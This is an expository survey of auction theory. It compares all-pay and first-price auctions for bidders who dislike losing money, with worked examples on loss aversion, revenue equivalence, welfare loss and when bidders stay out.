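# All-pay and first-price auctions when bidders dislike losing money

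## The two auctions and what it means to dislike losing money

First-price and all-pay auctions are two ways of selling one item by sealed bids, which bidders submit without seeing each other's. In both, the highest bidder gets the item and pays what she bid. The losers pay nothing in a first-price auction, but in an all-pay auction they pay their bids too. The two formats give much the same results when bidders care only about average profit, but bidders who dislike losing money may behave very differently in the two.

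Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo want the same item. It is worth 100 to Ana, 80 to Ben and 40 to Cleo, and they bid 50, 30 and 10.

| | Worth to bidder | Bid | First-price: pays | First-price: profit | All-pay: pays | All-pay: profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Ben | 80 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 | −30 |
| Cleo | 40 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| Seller receives | | | 50 | | 90 | |

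Ana does equally well under both rules. Ben and Cleo break even in the first-price auction and lose 30 and 10 in the all-pay auction, where the seller collects 90 instead of 50. Real bidders would adjust their bids to the format, so the table shows only who pays what for a given set of bids.

Many contests work like all-pay auctions, though few sellers hold one under that name. *On the Efficiency of All-Pay Mechanisms* (Christodoulou, Sgouritsa and Tang, 2015) gives the example of lobbying. The group that spends most improves its chances of swaying a government decision, and every group has spent its money whatever the government decides. *Heterogeneous risk/loss aversion in complete information all-pay auctions* (Chen, Ong and Segev, 2017) adds election campaigns, research races, college admission and job promotion. The bid is often effort rather than money. *Robust prizes in all-pay contests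 with loss aversion* (Ryvkin and Wu, 2026) describes an academic who spends a year improving his lectures in the hope of a teaching award. He cannot get the extra hours back if a colleague wins.

### Values, equilibrium and welfare

A bidder's value is how much money the item is worth to her, which is 100 for Ana. Most auction theory assumes that values are private. Ana knows her own value, while Ben and Cleo know only how likely each possible value is, for example that it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. Some work on all-pay auctions, including that of Chen and colleagues, instead assumes that everyone knows everyone's value.

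A bidding strategy is a rule that turns a value into a bid. For example, a bidder who always bids half her value bids 40 when her value is 80. A set of strategies is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium when no bidder can raise her expected utility by changing her bid, given the others' strategies and the probability distribution of their values. In a first-price auction with two bidders who care only about average profit, and whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, bidding half one's value is an equilibrium. If the rival follows this strategy, her bids are spread evenly between 0 and 50. A bidder with value 80 who bids 40 then wins with probability 0.8 and makes a profit of 40 if she wins, so her average profit is 32. Bidding 30 would make 50 with probability 0.6, and bidding 50 would make 30 for certain, so both average 30. No bid does better than 40, and the same calculation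 shows that half the value is the best bid for every other value.

In *Price of Anarchy for Mechanisms with Risk-Averse Agents*, Kesselheim and Kodric (2018) judge an outcome by its social welfare, the sum of all bidders' utilities and the seller's revenue. When utility is profit, the payments cancel, so social welfare equals the winner's value. For the three bids above, it is 50 + 0 + 0 + 50 = 100 in the first-price auction and 50 − 30 − 10 + 90 = 100 in the all-pay auction, which is Ana's value in both cases.

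The price of anarchy measures how much welfare is lost because bidders pursue their own interests. It is the best possible expected welfare divided by expected welfare in the worst equilibrium, so a value of 1 means no welfare is lost. Christodoulou and colleagues calculated that it is about 1.185 for an all-pay auction of one item in which bidders know each other's values and are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about expected profit. These bidders choose their bids partly at random, so the bidder who values the item most sometimes loses, but expected welfare is always at least about 84 per cent of the best possible.

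### Four ways to model the dislike

The models can be compared using a bidder who values the prize at 100 and is considering an all-pay bid of 20 with a 30 per cent chance of winning. She gains 80 if she wins and loses 20 otherwise, so her expected payoff is 0.3 × 80 − 0.7 × 20 = 10, and the bid is worth making if she is risk-neutral.

The standard model in economics applies a concave function U to profit, one that flattens as profit rises, so that each extra unit of money adds a little less than the one before. A bidder with such a utility is risk-averse: she prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. Kesselheim and Kodric illustrate this with a bidder of value 1 who can buy the item for certain at 0.9 or take a 10 per cent chance of getting it free. Both options average 0.1, and the risk-averse bidder takes the certain purchase. Fibich, Gavious and Sela (2006), in *All-pay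 auctions with risk-averse players*, set out what she maximises in each format. With v for her value, b for her bid, P for the chance that the bid wins, and U(0) = 0, the two expressions are:

- first-price: P·U(v − b)
- all-pay: P·U(v − b) + (1 − P)·U(−b)

Pease and Whitmeyer (2026), in *On Risk Aversion in Auctions*, call one bidder more risk-averse than another when her utility is a concave function of the other's, so her utility curve bends more. One of their sample functions is U(x) = x − εx². With ε = 0.005, the gain of 80 counts as 48 and the loss of 20 as −22. The bid is then worth 0.3 × 48 − 0.7 × 22 = −1, so a bidder with this utility would rather not make it.

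Welfare adds the bidders' utilities together, but concave utilities could each be on a different scale. Kesselheim and Kodric fix the scale so that a bidder who wins for free has utility equal to her value, and a bidder who wins and pays her full value has utility zero. Payments then no longer cancel out of welfare. If Ana has the sample utility above, her first-price profit of 50 counts as 75, and adding her payment of 50 brings welfare to 125, more than the item is worth to anybody. They note that their bounds also hold when one counts only the winner's value, so the conclusions do not depend on this choice.

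A kinked utility is simpler. It leaves gains as they are and multiplies losses by a penalty C of at least 1:

- u(x) = x when x is zero or more
- u(x) = C·x when x is below zero

With C = 1 the bidder is risk-neutral. With C = 2 the bid of 20 is worth 0.3 × 80 − 0.7 × 2 × 20 = −4. This function is also concave, but it bends only at zero, so it represents a dislike of losing money without a dislike of gambling in general. However large C is, the bidder is indifferent between a sure gain of 10 and a 10 per cent chance of 100. The kink also changes welfare without changing the winner. If Ben and Cleo have C = 2 in the all-pay auction above, their losses count as −60 and −20, the seller still receives 90, and welfare falls from 100 to 60. Chen and colleagues use a more flexible version, with a concave function for gains and a separate convex one for losses, so that each further unit lost hurts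 less than the one before. In their definition, one bidder is more loss-averse than another when every loss counts for more to the first.

The third approach leaves profit as it is and subtracts a penalty for how much it varies. Klose and Schweinzer (2019), in *Auctioning risk*, use average profit minus ν times its variance. In an all-pay auction the payoffs from winning and losing differ by v whatever the bid, so the variance is P(1 − P)v², here 2,100. With ν = 0.005, the bid is worth 10 − 10.5 = −0.5. Kesselheim and Kodric also study average profit minus γ times its standard deviation, with γ between 0 and 1. The standard deviation is v√(P(1 − P)), here about 45.8, so at γ = 0.5 the bid is worth 10 − 22.9 = −12.9.

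A penalty on spread applies to good surprises as well as bad ones, so a bidder may turn down a lottery that can only gain her money. For example, a free lottery that pays 7 with probability one sixth and 1 otherwise has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 2.24. Someone with γ = 1 would turn it down because the standard deviation exceeds the mean, even though it always pays at least 1. Kesselheim and Kodric build a case of this kind and call such preferences "very strange".

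In the fourth model a loss is a shortfall from what the bidder expected. Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, proposed that people judge outcomes against the expectations they rationally held shortly before. Ryvkin and Wu apply the idea to all-pay contests. For a single prize worth v, their bidder's utility is:

- [P − θP(1 − P)]·v − b, where θ = η(λ − 1)

Here η is the weight of these feelings relative to money, and λ is the factor by which a disappointment outweighs an equally large pleasant surprise. A winner is pleased because she had expected to miss the prize with probability 1 − P, while a loser is disappointed because she had expected to win it with probability P, and λ multiplies her disappointment. Adding these two feelings leaves the term with θ. With η = 0.5 and λ = 2, θ is 0.5 and the bid of 20 is worth 19.5 − 20 = −0.5.

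That is the same figure as under the variance penalty, because both models penalize the bidder in proportion to P(1 − P), which is greatest when winning and losing are equally likely. The two penalties grow differently with the value, since variance rises with its square. The kinked utility differs more fundamentally. A bidder with that utility dislikes having paid 20 for nothing, whereas the Ryvkin and Wu bidder always expected to pay the 20 and dislikes missing out on a prize she had partly expected to win.

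### Only the all-pay bidder can end below zero

A first-price bidder who bids below her value cannot lose money, because she pays only if she wins. An all-pay bidder can lose money after any positive bid, because she pays even if somebody outbids her. Kesselheim and Kodric trace the difference between the formats to this fact. The next table evaluates a bid of 20 with a 30 per cent chance of winning under every model in both auctions. The strengths of the dislikes are the illustrative ones used above.

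| Bidder's attitude | All-pay | First-price |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 10 | 24 |
| Concave utility, ε = 0.005 | −1 | 14.4 |
| Kinked utility, C = 2 | −4 | 24 |
| Variance, ν = 0.005 | −0.5 | 17.3 |
| Standard deviation, γ = 0.5 | −12.9 | 5.7 |
| Expectations, θ = 0.5 | −0.5 | 15.6 |

The kinked bidder values the first-price bid exactly as a risk-neutral bidder does, whatever the value of C, because no outcome triggers the penalty. If γ rises to 0.7, the bidder who penalizes standard deviation refuses the first-price bid as well, valuing it at −1.7, even though she cannot lose money on it.

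Raising a bid also affects risk differently in the two formats. Pease and Whitmeyer show that a higher bid in a first-price auction works like insurance, because it reduces the profit from winning and makes winning nothing less likely. They call one bid safer than another if a bidder who prefers it would still prefer it after becoming more risk-averse. When the bidder knows her value, the higher first-price bid is always safer. Their test does not rank bids this way in an all-pay auction. For a bidder with value 100, a bid of 20 yields 80 if she wins and −20 if she loses, while a bid of 40 yields 60 or −40. The higher bid leaves her worse off in either case but makes winning more likely, so greater risk aversion could push her either way.

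The claim that first-price bidders are safe from loss depends on measuring losses from zero. *Never Say Never* (2022) studies first-price auctions among bidders who measure losses from their expectations, as Kőszegi and Rabin proposed. Such a bidder feels a loss when somebody outbids her, though she pays nothing, and the loss is larger the more confident she was of winning. She can avoid this loss only by not bidding. In the table, the first-price bid is still worthwhile to her, but its value is 15.6, compared with 24 for a risk-neutral bidder. The 15.6 assumes that she thinks of the item and its price as a single profit.

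An all-pay bidder can always avoid the risk by opting out, which means bidding zero or not entering because every positive bid has negative expected utility. How much this matters depends on who opts out. If Cleo does, little changes, because she values the item least and was unlikely to win it. If Ana does, the item goes to someone who values it less, and Kesselheim and Kodric proved that this kind of loss can grow without limit. When does a dislike of losing money drive out the bidders who value the item most, and when does it only change what they bid?

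## Risk-neutral bidders: the same winners and revenue in both auctions

Risk-neutral bidders are the baseline for seeing what a dislike of losing money changes. When their values come from the same distribution, the bidder with the highest value always wins in both auctions, and the seller earns the same on average. This no longer holds when one bidder is stronger than the others, but the welfare loss stays moderate in both auctions.

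### Two bidders with values between 0 and 1

Suppose two bidders have independent values, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. In a first-price auction, bidding half one's value is an equilibrium, as in the example with values up to 100. Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions*, derive this by guessing that both bidders use the same rule s, under which a higher value means a higher bid, and then solving for s.

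A bidder with value v could bid as if her value were z. Her bid s(z) beats any rival whose value is below z, so it wins with probability z, and her expected profit is z·(v − s(z)). The rule s is an equilibrium only if she does best by bidding according to her true value, so the derivative of this profit with respect to z must be zero at z = v. The derivative of v·s(v) must therefore equal v, which gives v·s(v) = v²/2 and s(v) = v/2.

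The same method works for the all-pay auction, with a bidding rule a. The bidder pays a(z) whether or not she wins, so her expected profit is z·v − a(z). Setting the derivative to zero at z = v gives a′(v) = v. Since a bidder with value zero bids nothing, a(v) = v²/2.

Under these rules, a bidder with value v who bids as if her value were z has an expected profit of vz − z²/2 in both auctions. This is highest at z = v, where it equals v²/2. Bidding more than 1/2, the most a rival ever bids, only raises her payment. So a risk-neutral bidder with any given value makes the same average profit in either auction.

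The seller's average revenue is also the same, 1/3 in both auctions. In the first-price auction, the higher of the two values averages 2/3, and the winner pays half of it. In the all-pay auction, each bidder pays v²/2, which averages 1/6. The winner pays 1/4 on average and the loser 1/12. Each bidder's profit averages 1/6 in both auctions, so profits and revenue add up to 2/3. This is the average of the higher value and the largest total any auction could achieve.

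### The all-pay bid is the first-price bid times the chance of winning

In this example the all-pay bid v²/2 is the first-price bid v/2 multiplied by v, the chance of winning. The same rule holds for any number of bidders whose values all come from one distribution. A bidder's average payment is her bid times her chance of winning in the first-price auction, and her bid in the all-pay auction. If her average payment is the same in both auctions, her all-pay bid must equal her first-price bid times her chance of winning.

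For n bidders with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, Roughgarden and colleagues give the first-price bid of a bidder with value v as v·(n − 1)/n. The chance that all n − 1 rivals have lower values is v to the power n − 1. The next table multiplies the bid by this chance for a bidder with a middling value and one with a high value.

| Bidders | Value | First-price bid | Chance of winning | All-pay bid | Average revenue, both formats |
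|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.025 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.472 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.314 | 0.82 |

More competition raises every bid in the first-price auction. In the all-pay auction, it makes bidders with middling values bid close to zero, and even a bidder with a value of 0.9 bids less when there are ten bidders than when there are two. These bidders are risk-neutral, so their low bids reflect how rarely they win, not a dislike of risk.

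### Revenue equivalence

The payment rule drops out for a general reason. If a bidder's value in any auction rises by a small amount d and she keeps her bid, she wins as often and pays as much as before, so her average profit rises by d times her chance of winning. Adjusting her bid gains her almost nothing more, because the old bid was already the best one for a value very close to the new one. The slope of her profit as a function of her value therefore equals her chance of winning.

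That slope determines the profit, because a bidder with value zero makes zero profit and adding up the slopes from there gives the profit at every other value. In the two-bidder example, the slope is v and the profit is v²/2. If two auctions always give the item to the same bidder, they have the same slopes, so bidders make the same average profits in both and the seller gets the same average revenue. Economists call this revenue equivalence.

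*Open vs. Sealed* (Adadurov, Barseghyan and colleagues, 2026) lists the conditions for equal revenue: bidders are risk-neutral, they have independent private values from the same distribution, and the item goes to the bidder with the highest value. The paper also simulates five auction formats, including the first-price and all-pay auctions, for selling opportunities to profit from the order of transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. A few of these opportunities are worth far more than the rest, but with independent values all five formats still raised the same revenue.

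The equality disappeared when a high value for one bidder made high values for the others more likely. With five bidders and a moderate link between their values, an auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid raised 17 per cent more revenue than the first-price auction. Bidders who compete for the same trading profits see the same prices, so Adadurov and colleagues think such a link is plausible in their market.

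Revenue equivalence compares equilibria, so it would be of little use if each auction had many. When bidders' values are drawn from the same distribution, each of the two auctions has a single Bayes-Nash equilibrium, derived above for the uniform case. Ahunbay and Bichler (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Bayesian Coarse Correlated Equilibria*, asked whether bidders would also reach this equilibrium by trial and error, for example when software adjusts their bids from one auction to the next. Learning of this kind can lead to a broader set of outcomes, called coarse correlated equilibria, in which the bidders' strategies may be correlated.

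Ahunbay and Bichler proved that in the all-pay auction, whatever the distribution of values, the usual equilibrium is the only outcome in the broader set in which bidders share the same smooth rule and never bid less for a higher value. For the first-price auction, they also had to assume either that low values are more common than high ones or that a higher value always means a strictly higher bid. Otherwise, bidders with different values can settle on the same low bid, which reduces the seller's revenue. The all-pay formula is therefore the safer prediction when bidders learn as they go.

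### The same average with a wider spread

Equal averages can hide quite different risks. The next table takes a bidder with value 0.5 who faces one rival.

| | First-price | All-pay |
|---|---|---|
| Bid | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Profit if she wins (probability 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Profit if she does not (probability 0.5) | 0 | −0.125 |
| Average profit | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Standard deviation of profit | 0.125 | 0.25 |

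A bidder with value 0.5 does better in the all-pay auction than in the first-price auction if she wins, because she bid less, and worse if she doesn't. The standard deviation of a bidder's payoff is twice as large in the all-pay auction at every value in this example. One of the two bidders always loses money in the all-pay auction. A bidder with value 0.9 bids 0.405 and loses it only one time in ten. The average loss, counting wins as zero, is greatest for a bidder with value 2/3, who bids about 0.22 and loses it a third of the time.

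The all-pay auction is also riskier for the seller. In this example, its revenue ranges from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.21, while first-price revenue ranges from 0 to 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.12.

### When everyone knows the values

Now suppose that Ana and Ben know each other's values of 100 and 80. In a first-price auction, Ana then bids 80, or a cent more, and wins, because Ben cannot outbid her without paying more than the item is worth to him. The item goes to the bidder who values it more, Ana gains 20, and the seller receives 80.

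No pair of fixed bids is an equilibrium in the all-pay auction. If Ana were sure to bid 80, Ben would bid nothing. But if Ben were sure to bid nothing, Ana would bid a few cents, and then Ben would want to outbid her. Each therefore has to keep the other guessing. Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, studied such contests as a model of lobbying, and Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, worked out the full set of equilibria. For Ana and Ben the equilibrium is:

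- Ana picks a bid at random, with every amount between 0 and 80 equally likely.
- Ben bids nothing with probability 0.2. Otherwise he picks a bid at random in the same way as Ana.

To check this, suppose that Ben bids some amount x up to 80. He wins with probability x/80, and the item is worth 80 to him, so he gains x on average and pays x. His average profit is zero for every such bid, so he is willing to choose at random. If Ana bids x, she wins with probability 0.2 + 0.8·x/80, which is worth 20 + x to her. After paying x, she has an average profit of 20 for any bid up to 80. Neither gains from bidding above 80, since a bid of 80 already wins for certain.

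Cleo, whose value is 40, does not take part because any positive bid would lose her money on average. A bid of 40, for example, beats both of the others with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so it wins her 12 on average but costs 40. Hillman and Riley used the fact that even a risk-neutral bidder may opt out of an all-pay auction to explain why so few groups actively compete for many political favours.

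Write v1 for the higher value and v2 for the lower. Ben bids something with probability v2/v1, and when he does, his bid is as likely as Ana's to be the higher one. The weaker bidder therefore wins with probability v2/(2·v1), which is 40 per cent for Ben. Each time he wins, welfare falls short by the difference between the two values. As a share of v1, with r = v2/v1, the expected loss is:

- (r/2)·(1 − r)

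The loss is zero when the weaker bidder has no chance (r = 0) and when the two are equally strong (r = 1), because then it does not matter who wins. It is largest at r = 1/2, where it is 1/8 of the best possible welfare. The price of anarchy for two bidders is therefore 1/(7/8) = 8/7, or about 1.14. The next table keeps Ana's value at 100.

| Ben's value | Chance that Ben wins | Welfare, all-pay | Revenue, all-pay | Revenue, first-price |
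|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12.5% | 90.6 | 15.6 | 25 |
| 50 | 25% | 87.5 | 37.5 | 50 |
| 80 | 40% | 92 | 72 | 80 |
| 100 | 50% | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The seller bears the whole welfare loss from the all-pay auction, because Ana makes the difference between the two values in both auctions and Ben makes nothing in either. When Ben's value is 50, for instance, welfare and revenue are both 12.5 lower than in the first-price auction.

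Amann and Leininger (1996) note in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions* that the equilibrium is unique with two bidders. It is also unique with three or more bidders whose values all differ. Baye and colleagues found that when several bidders tie for the second-highest value, there is a continuum of equilibria that raise different revenues.

These ties also produce the largest welfare loss. Suppose Ana values the item at 100 and Ben values it at 57. Her average profit is 43 in any equilibrium, so her chance of winning, in percentage points, is 43 plus her average bid. Against Ben alone she bids 28.5 on average and wins about 72 per cent of the time. If a large crowd of bidders all value the item at 57, they also compete with one another, so Ana bids only about 21 on average and wins only 64 per cent of the time. Christodoulou and colleagues proved that this case, with an unlimited crowd, is the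 worst possible, which gives their figure of 1.185. They also showed that all-pay revenue never falls below half the second-highest value. In a first-price auction the seller gets at least the full second-highest value.

### When one bidder is stronger but values are private

When bidders' private values come from different distributions, the bidder with the lower value can win in both formats. Suppose that a weak bidder's value lies anywhere between 0 and 1 and a strong bidder's anywhere between 0 and 2. The weak bidder expects her rival to have a high value, so she bids a larger share of her own value than the strong bidder does. As a result, she sometimes wins even though the strong bidder values the item more.

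First-price equilibria of this kind rarely have a simple formula, though Vickrey found one for this case in 1961. In *An Explicit Solution for the Two-Bidder All-Pay Auction with Arbitrary Type Distributions*, Ding (2026) solved the two-bidder all-pay auction for any pair of distributions. The method ranks each bidder's possible values from lowest to highest and matches the ranks at which the two bidders bid the same amount. Two ranks match when 1/value, summed over all higher ranks, is the same for both bidders.

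In this example, a weak bidder whose value is a fraction p of the way up her range bids the same as a strong bidder whose value is a fraction p² of the way up his. In the all-pay auction, a weak bidder with value v bids (2/3)·v³ and a strong bidder with value v bids (2/3)·(v/2)^1.5. Both bid at most 2/3, as in the first-price auction.

| | First-price | All-pay |
|---|---|---|
| A weak bidder with value 0.9 beats a strong one with value up to | 1.44 | 1.62 |
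| Expected welfare (best possible: 1.083) | 1.063 | 1.050 |
| Expected revenue | 0.459 | 0.433 |

The first-price auction achieves 98 per cent of the best possible welfare and the all-pay auction 97 per cent. When the first-price auction picks the wrong winner, it is always the weak bidder. In the all-pay auction the wrong winner can be either bidder, since a weak bidder with a low value bids almost nothing. For example, a weak bidder who values the item at 0.3 loses to a strong bidder who values it at only 0.2. Ding proved that an all-pay auction with two bidders always picks the right winner only if their values come from the same distribution.

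The two auctions can have different results even when only one of the two values is uncertain. Jin and Lu (2022), in *First Price Auction is 1-1/e^2 Efficient*, consider a bidder whose value is certain to be 1 and a rival whose value lies anywhere between 0 and 1. In their first-price equilibrium, a rival with value 0.75 wins 55 per cent of the time, although the other bidder values the item more. By Ding's formula, the same rival wins 71 per cent of all-pay auctions with a bid of only 0.38, because the favourite often bids very little. A rival with a value below about 0.37 opts out of the all-pay auction. The first-price auction achieves about 96 per cent of the maximum welfare, and the all-pay auction about 92 per cent.

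### How much welfare private values can cost

Jin and Lu proved that expected welfare in any Bayes-Nash equilibrium of a first-price auction is at least 1 − 1/e² of the best possible, or about 86.5 per cent, and that this bound cannot be improved. It holds for any number of bidders and any value distributions. The price of anarchy is therefore about 1.157. Earlier proofs had guaranteed only 74.3 per cent, and the worst known example had an expected welfare of 86.9 per cent of the best possible.

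Their worst case resembles the one for all-pay auctions with known values. One bidder has a certain high value and faces many weaker bidders, each of whom has almost no chance alone. Jin and Lu construct examples that come arbitrarily close to 86.5 per cent, so the bound cannot be improved. Work from September 2026, including *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (2026), still cites it as tight. The bound applies when the bidders are buyers. For procurement auctions, where firms compete to do a job and the lowest bid wins, *At What Cost?* (2026) shows that the loss has no upper limit.

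The best general guarantee for the all-pay auction with private values is weaker. Roughgarden and colleagues use a method called smoothness to show that every Bayes-Nash equilibrium achieves at least half of the maximum welfare, so the price of anarchy is at most 2. Known values are a special case of private ones, so the worst case lies between 1.185 and 2. The figures of 8/7 and 1.185 are exact, since examples reach the first and come arbitrarily close to the second.

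The factor of 2 is exact only for coarse correlated equilibria, a wider class of outcomes than Bayes-Nash equilibria. In *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets*, Kroll, Schäfer and Tsikiridis (2026) constructed coarse correlated equilibria of a one-item all-pay auction that lose almost half the welfare. A proof that lowers the limit for Bayes-Nash equilibria would therefore have to use the fact that bidders choose their bids independently, which the smoothness method does not use.

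## One bidder against fixed rival bids: when staying out is best

A bidder who dislikes losses changes her own bids, and her rivals then change theirs in response. To isolate the first effect, suppose that one bidder knows the probabilities of her rivals' bids and cannot change them. The rival bids below are assumed and do not form an equilibrium. Pease and Whitmeyer start the same way, and warn that in equilibrium a bidder's beliefs about her rivals would shift along with everyone's attitude to risk.

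### The condition for staying out

Let v be the bidder's value, C her loss penalty and G(b) the chance that a bid of b wins. With the kinked utility, which multiplies losses by C and leaves gains alone, a bid of at most v is worth:

- first-price: G(b)·(v − b)
- all-pay: G(b)·(v − b) − (1 − G(b))·C·b

Staying out is worth zero. A positive all-pay bid is no better than that if the second expression is zero or less, which happens when:

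- C ≥ [G(b) / (1 − G(b))] · (v − b)/b

The right-hand side is the odds of winning times the gain from winning divided by the money at risk. For the bidder of the opening section, who values the prize at 100 and has a 30 per cent chance of winning with a bid of 20, it is (0.3/0.7) × (80/20), or about 1.71. She would accept that bid if C were 1.5 but not if it were 2. She stays out only if the condition holds at every positive bid, so her threshold for C is the highest value the right-hand side reaches.

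C does not appear in the first-price expression. In a first-price auction, a bid below v is never worth less than zero, and it is worth more than zero if it has any chance of winning. So no penalty can make the bidder stay out or change her best bid.

### A worked example

Suppose the item is worth 2 to the bidder. Her single rival bids 1 with probability 0.6 and 3 with probability 0.4.

| Bid | Chance of winning | All-pay, C = 1 | All-pay, C = 1.5 | All-pay, C = 2.25 | First-price, any C |
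|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.75 | −1.13 | 0 |
| Just above 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −1.05 | 0.3 |
| Just above 3 | 1 | −1 | −1.5 | −2.25 | −C |

The only bid worth considering is just above 1. A lower bid never wins, a bid between 1 and 3 costs more without winning more often, and a bid above 3 exceeds the value of the item. With a bid just above 1, an all-pay bidder gains 1 with probability 0.6 and loses 1 with probability 0.4, so the bid is worth 0.6 − 0.4·C. That is 0.2 for a risk-neutral bidder and −0.3 for a bidder with C = 2.25, and staying out is best when C is above 1.5. In a first-price auction, the same bid is worth 0.6 to both bidders.

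A penalty above 1.5 is not unusual. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated a median of 2.25 in a 1992 experiment on choices between gambles. In *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95 per cent probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. A bidder with a penalty of 1.955 values the all-pay bid at −0.18 and stays out.

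The first-price bidder is safe from losses only because she knows what the item is worth. Suppose instead that she learns only after the sale whether it is worth 4 or nothing, with equal chances. The average is still 2, so a risk-neutral bidder still values the bid just above 1 at 0.6 in the first-price auction and 0.2 in the all-pay auction. But a first-price winner now gains 3 or loses 1, so her bid is worth 0.9 − 0.3·C and she stays out when C exceeds 3. In the all-pay auction, the threshold falls from 1.5 to about 1.29. Pease and Whitmeyer make the general point that a higher first-price bid works as insurance only if winning cannot leave the bidder worse off than losing.

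### Staying out is safer than any all-pay bid

The argument also holds without the kink. A bidder who prefers the safer of two bids still prefers it after becoming more risk averse, and the same holds if one option is staying out. *Playing It Safe* (Pease and Whitmeyer, 2023) shows that when neither of two actions is better in every case, one is safer exactly when all its payoffs, in the cases where the two differ, lie within the range of the other's payoffs.

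A bidder in an all-pay auction gets v − b if she wins and −b if she loses, while staying out gives her zero, which lies between the two. So if she prefers staying out to a given bid, she will still prefer it when she becomes more risk averse, whatever her increasing utility function. Disliking losses may raise or lower the bid of someone who takes part, but it cannot draw in someone who would otherwise stay out. In a first-price auction, the worst result of a bid below v is zero, so no bidder with an increasing utility function gains by staying out.

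### When no penalty is large enough

Some all-pay bidders take part however much they hate losing money. One reason is that a bid below v may be certain to win. For example, when Ana and Ben know each other's values of 100 and 80, Ana can guarantee a profit of 20 by bidding 80, so she takes part whatever the value of C.

Ben is in the opposite position. Ana's bids are spread evenly between 0 and 80, so a bid of x wins with odds of x to 80 − x, and the gain per unit at risk is (80 − x)/x. The odds times this ratio equal 1 at every bid below 80. Ben is therefore indifferent between all his bids when the penalty C is 1, and staying out is best for him when C is above 1. But if he stayed out, Ana could win with a few cents instead of bidding 40 on average. The fixed-bid calculation therefore gives a bidder's reaction but not the outcome of the auction.

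A bidder also stays in if very small bids win often enough. Suppose her rival is one of the two risk-neutral bidders with values between 0 and 1, who each bid half the square of their value. A bid of b then wins with probability √(2b). If the item is worth 0.5 to her, a bid of 0.005 wins one time in ten and is worth making if C is below 11. A bid of 0.00005 wins one time in a hundred and is worth making if C is below about 101. However large C is, some bid is small enough to be worth making. With C = 2.25 she cuts her bid from 0.125 to about 0.043 and wins 29 per cent of the time instead of 50, but still bids. In the worked example above she leaves because the rival never bids less than 1, so small bids never win.

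If the seller may fail to deliver, no bid guarantees a win. Odahara (2026), in *The Upside of Unreliability*, studies a wealthy bidder facing two rivals who bid their entire budgets. Each rival's budget is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1. The format is a silent war of attrition. Every loser pays what he bid, and the winner pays only as much as the strongest loser. With probability q, the seller keeps all the bids and delivers nothing.

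If the item is worth 7/6 to the wealthy bidder, a bid of 1 beats both rivals. He gains 1/2 on average if the seller delivers and loses 1 otherwise. Even a risk-neutral bidder stays out once q, the chance that the seller doesn't deliver, reaches one third. If he counts losses double, he stays out once q reaches one fifth. Odahara argues that his staying out can help consumers if he is a ticket reseller and his rivals are fans with less money but a stronger wish to attend.

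### Rare high bids

A small chance of being outbid may deter a bidder, but only if the penalty or the stake is large. Suppose the item is worth 2 and the rival bids 3 with probability q and a lower "usual" bid otherwise. If she enters the all-pay auction, her best bid is just above the usual one. The table gives the penalty at which she stays out.

| Chance of the high bid | Usual bid 1 | Usual bid 1.5 | Usual bid 1.8 |
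|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 20% | 4 | 1.33 | 0.44 |
| 10% | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| 5% | 19 | 6.3 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 99 | 33 | 11 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 333 | 111 |

An entry of 1 or less means that even a risk-neutral bidder has no reason to bid. When the usual bid is 1, a bidder with a penalty of 2 stays out only if the rival bids high at least a third of the time. When she must risk 1.8 to gain 0.2, a chance of about 5 per cent is enough to keep her out. But if the chance is one in a thousand, she stays out only with a penalty above 100, even in the last column, and that is far above what experiments have found. Kesselheim and Kodric use such penalties to prove that the all-pay welfare loss has no limit. In their proof, the penalty grows as the equilibrium chance of a high bid shrinks towards zero.

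With the kinked utility, multiplying every amount by a thousand does not change the bidder's choice, because only the ratio of gain to loss matters. The size of the amounts does matter if her utility is curved throughout, as with U(x) = 1 − e^(−x). Suppose the usual rival bid is 1 and there is a 10 per cent chance of the high bid. A bid just above 1 then gives her a 90 per cent chance of gaining about 1 and a 10 per cent chance of losing about 1. Its expected utility is 0.9 × 0.63 − 0.1 × 1.72, or about 0.40, so she bids. If every amount is three times as large, she has a 90 per cent chance of gaining 3 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 3. The bid now earns 2.4 on average, but its expected utility is about −1.05, so she stays out.

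### Formats in between

Losers in real contests often recover part of their spending. *All-Pay Auctions with Different Forfeits* (2026) cites lawsuits that shift some costs to the other side and failed projects whose technology has other uses. It models such cases with a rule under which the winner pays her bid and each loser pays a fraction β of his. This is the first-price auction when β = 0 and the all-pay auction when β = 1.

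Losing now costs β·b, so C·β replaces C in the condition for staying out. The threshold in the worked example becomes 1.5/β, which is 3 if losers get half their money back and 6 if they get three quarters back. A bidder with C = 2.25 takes part if β is below two thirds.

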